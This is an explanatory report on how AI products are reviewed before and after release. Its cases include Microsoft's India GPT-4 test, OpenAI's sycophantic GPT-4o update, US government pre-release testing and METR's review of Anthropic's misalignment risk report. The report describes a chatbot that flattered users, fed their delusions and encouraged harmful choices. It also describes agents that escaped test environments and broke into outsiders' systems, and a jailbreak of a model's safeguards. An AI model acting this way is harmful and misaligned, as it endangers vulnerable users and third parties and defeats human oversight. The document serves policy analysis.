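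If only tests need approval, a company can avoid review by launching a change to everybody without measuring the effects, or by keeping its results secret. Eric Meslin, a bioethicist, warned in Relias Media's *Social Media Study Faces Storm* that attacking Facebook could drive such research underground. A rule based on how much harm a change could do would apply whether or not the company planned to study its effects.

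### Microsoft's safety board and the test in India

Microsoft builds OpenAI's models into its own products. In 2021 the two companies set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review the most capable models before release. According to Microsoft, a model that reaches certain levels of capability must go to the board before its first release or before a company builds it into another product. Microsoft says GPT-4, which OpenAI released publicly in March 2023, went through this review.

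Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing*, an Indian newspaper's account of a 2026 *New Yorker* investigation, reports that Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing search users in India before the board had cleared it. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, but the same account says that OpenAI's leadership did not know of it at the time, so the advice may have come from more junior staff. Tasha McCauley, a member of OpenAI's board of directors, heard about the test informally after a meeting in which the chief executive, Sam Altman, had not mentioned it.

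Microsoft first told *The New York Times* that the Indian tests had not involved GPT-4, then confirmed after the *New Yorker* article that they had involved GPT-4. In an earlier statement, quoted in Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney*, the company said it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020 with earlier models. That could also be true, since it describes only the start of testing.

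People in India were already using the product during this test, though a company might call it a staged release and consider it cautious. A rule that requires review "before release" has to say whether a public trial counts as release and who must grant access. A trial also helps only if someone acts on what it reveals. Early testers had reported problems with Microsoft's chatbot before an American journalist made its disturbing conversations famous.

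A later dispute over a safety board came up in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Mira Murati, the company's former chief technology officer, testified in a deposition that Sam Altman had falsely told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the board (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). She was under oath, but she now runs a competing company, and Musk owns another. If her account is accurate, the board's weakness was that one executive's word could lead a manager to believe a model had legitimately bypassed it. A written waiver sent directly from the lawyers to the board would have quickly settled whether they had approved the exemption.

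### Axon's resignations

Axon makes Taser stun guns and other equipment for police. Its AI and Policing Technologies Ethics Board advised the company for three years. In June 2022, without consulting the board first, Axon announced plans for Taser-armed drones in schools. According to Schuett, Reuel and Carlier in *How to design an AI ethics board*, nine of the eleven members resigned, which effectively ended the board.

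The members could not block the plan, but their positions gave them some influence over it. Axon paused the project within days of announcing it, amid heavy public criticism, and the resignations added to the embarrassment. But a member can resign only once, and the board then loses someone who cared enough to object. Axon's next ethics council had the narrower task of giving feedback on a limited number of products, with an emphasis on racial equity.

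Google closed its external AI council one week after announcing it, because of protests over some of its members.

### Meta's automated reviews

In May 2025, NPR reported from internal documents that Meta, Facebook's parent company, planned to automate up to 90% of the risk assessments it makes before changing its products. Until then, human reviewers had examined changes for risks to privacy, to young people and from harmful content. Under the plan, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an immediate decision from an AI system, with a list of requirements to meet before launch.

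Meta answered that it was automating only low-risk decisions and would keep human experts for new or complicated problems. But according to NPR's documents, the company was also considering automation for sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young users. In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in the group responsible for these reviews, and Business Insider reported that the company attributed the cuts to its progress with automation.

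An instant check is easily fast enough for the airline example, where review before launch was worthwhile only if it took less than half a day. For low-risk changes, it could catch simple mistakes with almost no delay or expense. But the system has only what the product team writes in the questionnaire, and the team wants to launch. It took people to notice what was missing from GAO's application for the invented gel. Meta could test how well its system detects such omissions by having people regularly repeat a random sample of the automated decisions, including those the system rated as low risk.

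### What makes a company board work

Companies keep their methods private, so researchers have rarely been able to study the internal boards that review algorithms. For *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024) interviewed 17 people who build, use or evaluate AI in companies, government, universities and nonprofits. Eight worked with such a board. The boards differed most in how much they reviewed and whether they could stop anything.

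| Sector | What the board reviews | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Projects according to risk | Board only advises |
| Technology | Documentation | Board only advises |
| Health | Everything | Majority vote |
| Health | Documentation | Unanimous vote |
| Health | Everything | The two chairs |
| Health | Projects whose developers ask for it | Board only advises |
| Finance (two boards) | Everything, in more depth for higher risks | Consensus |

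Banks and hospitals already had departments that checked risky decisions, and a board for algorithms could join them. Ten of the 17 people said this kind of fit with existing procedures was important to success, making it the most commonly named factor. Six mentioned support from senior leaders. One bank employee said low-risk models could get approval almost instantly, while complicated ones took two weeks to a month. At one health organization, a tool connected to patients' electronic records could take more than a year to get approved, with several checkpoints of three to seven weeks each.

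Money was the most common obstacle. Thirteen people described a conflict between responsible practice and profit, and seven said that colleagues saw governance as a loss because it slowed development. A few feared that governance jobs would be among the first cut in a downturn. Six said that responsibility was hard to enforce, especially where the board could only advise.

The interviews also suggest that a company can't simply copy a university's review board. No participant thought such a board was enough for AI. Its authority usually covers only research, many data projects are exempt, and it wasn't designed to monitor a product for years after launch. One health organization required both board review and AI review, and kept the two entirely separate.

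Hadley and colleagues conclude that algorithm boards are among the more effective forms of internal control. Their evidence supports only the weaker claim that people who work with such boards tend to prefer them to the alternatives. The researchers sought out people likely to take part in responsible AI work, and they had no data on harm prevented. With only eight boards, nobody can separate the effect of a veto from the effect of working in a heavily regulated industry.

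Schuett and colleagues treat whether a board's decisions are binding as one of the main choices in designing it. They also warn that other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they expect the board to do it. A veto would have helped Axon's board only if the company had brought it the drone plan, and Microsoft's case suggests that even a required review can fail if staff can launch without it. A company could prevent this with release software that blocks customers' access to a model until the board approves it. Emergency fixes would need an exception, and the board would have to see every use of it.

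Almost none of the people interviewed could say how they would know if their board was succeeding. Some counted reviews or registered tools, and one suggested a good reputation and no lawsuits. But counting reviews or tools only measures how busy a board is, and a lack of lawsuits may only mean that nobody has noticed the harm. Two people wanted to record the mistakes their boards caught before launch, which is closer to the purpose of review. A company could also occasionally submit a product with a known flaw, as GAO did with its gel, to see whether the board finds it.

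## OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o: approved, then withdrawn

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in a way that made its chatbot, ChatGPT, so agreeable that it praised bad ideas and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company had tested the update in several ways and could have stopped it, but released it to everyone and then withdrew it within days. OpenAI publicly explained twice that spring how the update had passed its checks, which companies rarely do after releasing a faulty product.

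### How the update learned to flatter

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates such a model. It first trains the model on examples of ideal answers. It then scores answers the model generates and trains the model to produce more like the high-scoring ones. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users, so the model's behavior depends on how much weight each signal gets.

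The April update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, changed how the model used memory, and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked like an improvement by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

### The checks before launch

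For the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had made many versions of the update and kept the few that scored best on intelligence and safety. Of these, the one that did best with users was called HH internally.

| Check | What it looked at | Result |
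|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly help for malicious users; also answers about suicide and health | Among the best versions |
| Expert testers | How the model felt in conversation | Slightly off |
| Trial on a small share of users | Thumbs up or down, preferences between answers, usage | Users liked it and returned more often |

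The two accounts differ about the expert testers. OpenAI says that none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both statements could be true if the discussion never became a formal finding. Either way, the people who approved the update knew that experienced testers were uneasy.

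OpenAI has said it had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because of testers' subjective impressions. It launched the update because users in the trial had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. Only the safety tests could formally block a launch. The testers' opinion was advisory, like that of the company boards without a veto, so management could go ahead even though the testers had noticed the flaw, at least vaguely.

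### Release and rollback, April 24 to 29

OpenAI began releasing the update on April 24 and finished the next day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that it had improved the model's intelligence and personality. Users complained right away. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Other complaints were more serious. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji et al., 2026) describes users whom the chatbot encouraged to stop taking their medication.

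Staff watched the feedback over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as they intended. Late that night they tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

OpenAI completed the rollback about four days after it completed the release, the same interval the rough calculation assumed for the airline's chatbot. Having an earlier version to restore helped a great deal. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, point out that a company correcting a system already in use has no time to retrain it fully.

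The speed also depended on the kind of fault. Flattery affected nearly everyone and produced funny screenshots, so complaints spread quickly. Dai and colleagues warn that many serious faults affect only a few users and would never be the subject of popular posts.

### Why the user trial gave the wrong answer

OpenAI's trial was an A/B test that compared the new version with the old one on a small number of users. A trial like this can serve as prior review because the company can still decide against a wider release, but the trial can only detect what the company measures.

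OpenAI measured users' approval, which flattery raises. It had trained the update partly on thumbs-up clicks and then judged it by thumbs-up clicks in the trial, so any bad habit that earned clicks in training would earn them again in the trial. The trial was also poor at detecting slow effects. A user may enjoy flattery at first but tire of it within days. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

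OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, though it could have had one. Its published guidelines discouraged the behavior, a researcher had described the risk in 2021, and its competitor Anthropic had built a test in 2022. A simple test would show the model the same weak business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and compare its assessments. A few hundred such pairs would probably have revealed the bias, which users noticed within a day.

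### How many tests it takes to rule out a rare fault

Rare faults are much harder to find before release, for a statistical reason. Suppose a chatbot does something dangerous in a share p of its conversations. The chance that n independent test conversations all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

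(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of 1 − p is about −p when p is small. If 300 conversations show no fault, the true rate could still be 1 in 100. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 conversations without a fault.

ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. If each had only one conversation a week, that would be about 71 million conversations a day. A fault that appears in 1 of every 10,000 conversations would then occur about 7,000 times on the first day, though someone would still have to recognize it.

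Software can run 30,000 test conversations cheaply. But the formula holds only if the conversations are independent and resemble real use, and 30,000 prompts written by one team may all miss the same situation. Testers can find faults sooner by deliberately choosing difficult cases, as OpenAI now does for conversations about mental health. The failure rate in the test then no longer indicates how often the fault occurs in ordinary use.

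None of this excuses the April launch, because a few testers had sensed the problem. The limit matters more for the rare, dangerous replies that some distressed users received.

### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's two accounts contain a long list of promised changes. Some of them have left public evidence.

| Promise | What followed |
|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before launch | OpenAI published sycophancy scores with GPT-5, its next default model, in August 2025 |
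| Test behavior more widely | In October 2025 it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests |
| Explain small updates and their known limitations | It published test results for an update to GPT-5 that October |
| Let users choose a personality | They could by October 2025 |
| Let behavior problems block a launch, even if user trials look good | Hard to check from outside |
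| Give hands-on testing more weight | Hard to check from outside |
| Let volunteers try some updates early | Promised only "in some cases" |

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that in new tests on difficult conversations about mental health, the August version of GPT-5 behaved as intended only 27% of the time, and the October version 92%. According to OpenAI's addendum to the GPT-5 safety report, the company built the tests around cases its existing models did not yet handle ideally, so the first figure does not mean that GPT-5 usually responded badly. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 three months after its promises, but before it had made this test part of its standard checks.

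OpenAI's most important promise was about what it would do when testers and user data disagree. Outsiders could confirm that it had kept this promise only if it disclosed a launch it had stopped. The company is still under commercial pressure. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure ever. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. HH had done well in its trial partly because it brought people back daily.

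### Harm that the rollback did not undo

The version that OpenAI restored was also too flattering. It dated from late March, and Altman acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because doing so would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. The March version therefore remained the default until August.

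The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to the hospital and three died. The chatbot told an accountant in New York that he was living in a computer simulation, and a recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet. Some of the crises lasted for weeks or months, in private, while the complaints about flattery took a weekend to reach OpenAI. Cases collected by journalists can't show how common such crises were or whether ChatGPT caused them.

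In October 2025 OpenAI published its first estimates of the share of users who showed signs of distress in a given week. The last column applies these estimates to the 800 million weekly users that the Times reported.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
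| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people appear in more than one row. OpenAI warns that the estimates may change considerably as its methods improve. Many of these people would have been in distress without ChatGPT. The figures were also collected after GPT-5's release, so they don't show whether the flattering versions made matters worse.

### The lawsuits

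Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and died in April. Those conversations started before the April update, so the update alone can't explain his death. His parents sued OpenAI in August. According to Fortune (2025), they allege that its systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them, because the company put engagement ahead of safety.

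OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In its court filing, reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), it said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. His earlier suicidal thoughts bear directly on causation. The referrals are a weaker defense, because the Times reports that the chatbot also discouraged him from telling his family. More than 100 referrals would also suggest that the software had repeatedly detected the danger.

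The case is now part of a large group of coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI. A San Francisco court coordinated twelve of them in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The motion that led to the order, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists the deaths of five people aged 16 to 48. The group had grown to 33 cases by December 1, 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI says, a service. If it is a product, the families can argue that its design was defective without having to prove that OpenAI was careless.

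The estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, is also suing in federal court, where a judge refused in April 2026 to pause the case while a related state lawsuit continued (Daily Journal, 2026). Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight more states followed on October 14. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain that these states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims of safety, and that they cite sycophancy as evidence that it manipulated users to build dependence.

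More than fifteen months after the Raines sued, the parties are still arguing about which kind of law applies. The lawsuits may have influenced OpenAI much sooner through publicity. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that within days of the Raines' filing, the company announced a 120-day plan that included stronger protections for teenagers. OpenAI had also begun using models that follow safety guidelines more consistently for conversations that showed acute distress. Some of this work was already under way, since OpenAI's head of safety systems had presented plans for protecting vulnerable users in June.

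### What monitoring could have seen, and when

In the spring of 2025, OpenAI was searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for self-harm or psychological distress. This and the Raines' allegation can both be true if software rated the messages and no employee looked at the ratings.

OpenAI had reasons to look earlier. Around 2020 Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at the company, tested how its technology answered questions about suicidal thoughts and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. In the fall of 2024 OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though this may be because unhappy people use chatbots more. In March 2025 Altman and other leaders received many strange emails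 from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no human ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it.

Even modest monitoring could have measured the problem by then. At the rates OpenAI later published, a random sample of 100,000 users would include about 70 whose conversations in a given week showed possible psychosis or mania, and about 150 whose conversations showed explicit signs of suicidal intent. Clinicians could have read those conversations and judged the model's replies.

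A user trial could have shown whether the chatbot was causing distress, which monitoring alone would not have shown. Suppose 0.07% of the old version's users showed signs of psychosis or mania, and the new version raised that share by half. A trial with about 112,000 users in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, if the company could reliably identify the affected users. Those groups would be a tiny share of the chatbot's 500 million users. But delusions take time to develop, so the trial would have had to run for weeks, delaying the update.

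Such a rare condition is difficult to identify reliably. When 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, software that detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag about 16 people wrongly for each one it flags correctly. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms. These do little damage if they lead to a more careful reply, but far more if the company calls a parent or the police.

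Dangerous conversations can also be long, with scattered warning signs. In a post on helping people in crisis, OpenAI admitted that its filters had sometimes let harmful content through because they rated it as less serious than it was. In May 2026, more than a year after the strange emails, the company introduced short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses about suicide and self-harm then improved by 39% in tests that ran across several conversations. OpenAI ran these tests itself on simulated cases, so they don't show how many people the notes have protected.

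More monitoring means less privacy. OpenAI now searches for discussions of suicide and can alert parents if a child appears to be planning self-harm. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action in which two users allege that the company misled them about how private their conversations were, and that outside contractors review millions of chats.

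Dai and colleagues propose a less intrusive source of information, a system in which people report bad experiences and someone looks for patterns across the reports. It would have worked well for detecting the flattery, but it would work less well for people with delusions, who may not think anything is wrong. The people who emailed Altman in March were not complaining. Relatives could also file reports, but only if they had noticed a problem. Charbel Habib's 15-year-old son, Mathias, died by suicide in April 2026 after discussing it with ChatGPT. Habib, who is now among those suing OpenAI, said the family had never worried about the chatbot.

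## US government testing of frontier models before release

OpenAI alone decided whether its April 2025 update was ready for the public. In 2026 the US government began asking to test the most capable models before release. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, invites AI companies to give federal agencies early access to certain frontier models. The order deals mainly with hacking. A model that is good at finding weaknesses in software can help engineers repair them, but it can also help criminals and foreign governments break in.

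The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian office in the Commerce Department, had already run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. According to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI had agreed to take part. AI companies also supply versions with weaker safeguards, so testers can see what a model would do for someone who bypassed the usual ones.

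### What the order says

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack and to design a voluntary framework for cooperating with developers. The process had to include a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting other officials.

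Under that framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building will be covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners". The developer and the government together choose these partners, who use the model early to find and fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Elsewhere, the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that may need such help.

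The 30 days therefore end when the partners get the model, which may be well before its public release. The order sets no limit on that gap. In May, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described an earlier draft that would have asked for access at least 90 days before public release.

Participation is voluntary. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory license or clearance for releasing a model. Formally, the framework isn't prior review, because a developer is free to ignore the results. But the order leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, and one agency used such a power ten days later.

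### The releases of June and July

On June 12 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security imposed export controls on two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the directive barred all foreign nationals from using them, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic redeploys Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US lifts export curbs*. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026), a brief in a lawsuit over the framework, says Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply.

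Anthropic believed the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get past a model's safeguards. As the company understood it, the technique involved simply asking Fable 5 to read a particular program's code and fix the flaws. This had revealed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could also find. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, so this account comes mainly from Anthropic.

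Before Fable 5 launched, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours over several weeks attacking its safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, one that works for a wide range of requests, but Anthropic warned that narrower ones were likely. The government later recalled the model it had helped to test, apparently over the kind of weakness Anthropic had said to expect. Testing before release does little to determine whether a model should launch if nobody has agreed beforehand which results should stop it.

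Two weeks later, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners that the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time that the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. OpenAI agreed, but wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users who need them, including people who defend computer systems. Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026) reported that the White House cleared the wider launch after technical tests and talks with OpenAI's executives.

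| Model | What the government did | Effect on access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Imposed export controls on June 12, after launch | Off for all users; Mythos 5 came back first for selected organizations; controls ended on June 30 |
| GPT-5.6 | Asked for a limited launch | Selected partners from June 26, everyone from July 9 |
| Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber | Received the model before its release in July | No known delay |

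The controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days, and GPT-5.6 spent 13 days in limited release. The government may not be responsible for all 13 days, because OpenAI had its own reasons for wanting a phased release and used the preview to check whether its new safeguards were blocking legitimate work.

### A framework that outsiders can't read

A White House official said the agencies finished the framework by their August deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). On August 4 the White House went over the framework with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies, but it did not plan to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

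Most of what outsiders know comes from people who were briefed at those meetings and spoke to Axios. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on August 4 that a covered model must be closed, state-of-the-art and a risk to national security, but that the framework does not clearly define the last two terms. The framework excludes open models, which anyone can download and which cannot be recalled. Officials from several parts of the administration would conduct the 30-day review, during which the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log who used it.

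Officials also encouraged companies to hand over models that were nearly ready for release rather than early versions. This makes the tests more accurate, since the last stages of training can change what a model does. It also makes delay more likely, because a company that learns of a problem in the final month has little time to fix it before the planned release date.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy asked four agencies on August 7 for the text of the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority behind it. It sued on September 1. Two weeks later the government handed over 132 pages of records, almost entirely blacked out. Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry who saw the records, found little beyond the names of two officials who had taken part in the discussions (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). The two sides reached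 an agreement that month, but the Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Classifying the tests themselves makes sense because a company could train its model to do badly on tests it had seen, and a published list of successful attacks would help attackers. But the order calls for classifying only the benchmarking process. Publishing the rest, such as how long a review may take or how a hospital becomes a trusted partner, would help attackers very little.

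Secrecy also favors the companies that attended the briefing. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wants the framework published. A smaller developer that wasn't invited can't prepare for a review whose terms it hasn't seen, and its investors can't estimate how long the review will delay a release.

Participation seems to be high among the leading companies. OpenAI said within days of the order that it would comply. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". After June, companies also knew that an agency could shut down a model in an afternoon. These pressures give the voluntary framework some of the force of prior review, without the published criteria or right of appeal that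 usually come with a legal power to block. Since neither the participants nor the results are public, outsiders can't tell whether the finished framework has delayed or changed any release.

### American tests before British ones

Britain's AI Security Institute had also been testing American models before release. In late September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give it new models until US agencies had checked them. According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the White House wanted to make sure that US systems were secure before the models went to partners. Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) quotes a simpler explanation from the White House, "Because they're American companies".

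The first reason would justify only a short wait while engineers repaired American systems, but the second has no clear endpoint. Anthropic responded by limiting the institute's access to its new model Claude Mythos 5.1, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), a Russian newspaper report that draws on Politico. On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request and that developers could again share models with Britain before release (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026)).

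A second tester can catch many flaws that the first misses. If each institute catches half of all serious flaws, and their misses are unrelated, the two together catch three-quarters. The real gain is probably smaller because testers tend to try similar attacks, though reviewers can disagree widely about the same case, as the ethics boards did over the genetics study. Two institutes can test at the same time, so the second need not add delay.

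### The case for testing before release

A company can almost immediately withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, as Anthropic showed in June, but that doesn't undo what people have already done with it. If a criminal group uses a new model to break into a hospital network on the first day, switching the model off won't bring back the stolen records. This is the irreversible harm, I, in the rough calculation, and it may be very large here.

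Suppose a new frontier model is worth $20 million a day more to its users than the model it replaces, and that there is again a 2.5% chance that review finds a serious flaw. A 13-day delay then costs $260 million, and is worthwhile if the flaw would have caused more than about $10 billion in irreversible harm. For a 30-day delay, the threshold is $24 billion. These inputs are invented, but they suggest that a month's delay is hard to justify for most products and could be justified for a model able to disrupt banks or power supplies in many places at once. If agencies test while the company is still finishing its own checks, review adds less delay, and a less harmful flaw would be enough to justify it.

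The waiting time also lets trusted partners use the new model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers get the same tool. The calculation leaves out this benefit, which exists even if the reviewers find nothing wrong. It is the strongest argument for the order's design, but it applies much better to hacking than to a fault like flattery, against which no outside group could prepare a defense.

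Shavell's question of who knows more about the risk also supports government testing. Companies know their models best, but an intelligence agency is likely to know more about which weaknesses foreign governments are looking for and which American systems are exposed. The think tank IAPS welcomed the order as a stronger partnership between government and industry and the start of institutions the country will need as models improve.

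Holding back a model for review prevents harm mainly when that model is clearly ahead of everything else available, because otherwise attackers can use another one. Anthropic made this point about Fable 5 when it argued that competing models could find the same vulnerabilities. An open model of similar ability, which the framework does not cover, would further weaken the case for holding a model back.

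### One agency, no published criteria

The order doesn't define "advanced cyber capabilities". The law firm Wilson Sonsini expects the definition to be worked out in the classified process, and notes that developers will learn their results only "as appropriate". A company may therefore learn that its model is covered without learning why, so it wouldn't know what to change.

Iris Liu, writing in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The text limits the director's role slightly, since the Treasury and the cybersecurity agency help develop the tests and the director must consult other officials. But no one outside the government takes part, and the consulted officials have no stated power to overrule the director.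 Ethics boards, by contrast, work from published criteria, and a federal office can inspect them.

Liu proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards. These centers have secure buildings and technical staff and do not depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organization does.

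The second proposal would cost little and would make favoritism easier to spot. The first would help with technical errors but would provide less independence than it appears to, because these centers work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. An assessor from CAISI would be further removed from the intelligence agencies. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) pointed out that the order gives CAISI no role. Officials must, however, consult NIST, CAISI's parent agency.

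Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it has asked for a statute to govern that power, with a process that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. A statute could require written reasons, a deadline and an appeal, all of which were missing in June. It would also turn a voluntary arrangement into binding review before release, so excessive caution by reviewers would do more harm. To make that harm visible, the agencies could publish yearly figures on how many models they tested, how long each review took and how many releases they delayed, without revealing the tests themselves.

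### Harm before release

All of these proposals assume that the danger begins when a company releases a model. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks on their own, had left test environments and broken into other systems. Those systems belonged to outsiders who were not customers, and a review scheduled for the month before release might have come too late to protect them.

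A company starts running a new model long before it sells it. Staff test it, connect it to tools and may use it in their own research. The framework partly addresses this by restricting and logging employees' access during the government's review, but reportedly only for that 30-day period, when the model is nearly finished. The restrictions would be at least as useful in the preceding months, when the company knows less about how the model behaves.

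Testing under the order also covers only part of the risk. A hacking test shows what a model can do when someone asks it to hack. Whether an agent will break into a system unasked depends on its training and on how well its test environment is sealed. A hacking test also gives a capable model both the tools and a reason to break into systems, so the government's reviewers need strong containment too.

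Checks after release don't fit much better. Monitoring customers' conversations would miss an agent running in a company's own laboratory. The order tells prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers illegally, but that instruction is hard to apply when an agent breaks in during a test and nobody intended it. The victims can complain or sue, and the European Commission has reportedly asked both companies how they contain their models, but by then the break-in has happened. Preventing it requires someone to examine how the company works while it is developing the model.

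### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an outside review of part of Anthropic's risk report on October 20, 2026. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers did not intend.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such a catastrophe. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and to the training meant to give the models good aims. This is reassuring about July 2026 but offers little reassurance about the next model. Of the three protections, limited capability is the only one Anthropic is working to remove, so each more capable model weakens the argument.

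METR also acknowledged the limits of its review. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. A reviewer who would probably reach the same verdict if the risk were somewhat higher has not provided much evidence that it is low, so METR's agreement is better read as an informed opinion than as a test that Anthropic passed.

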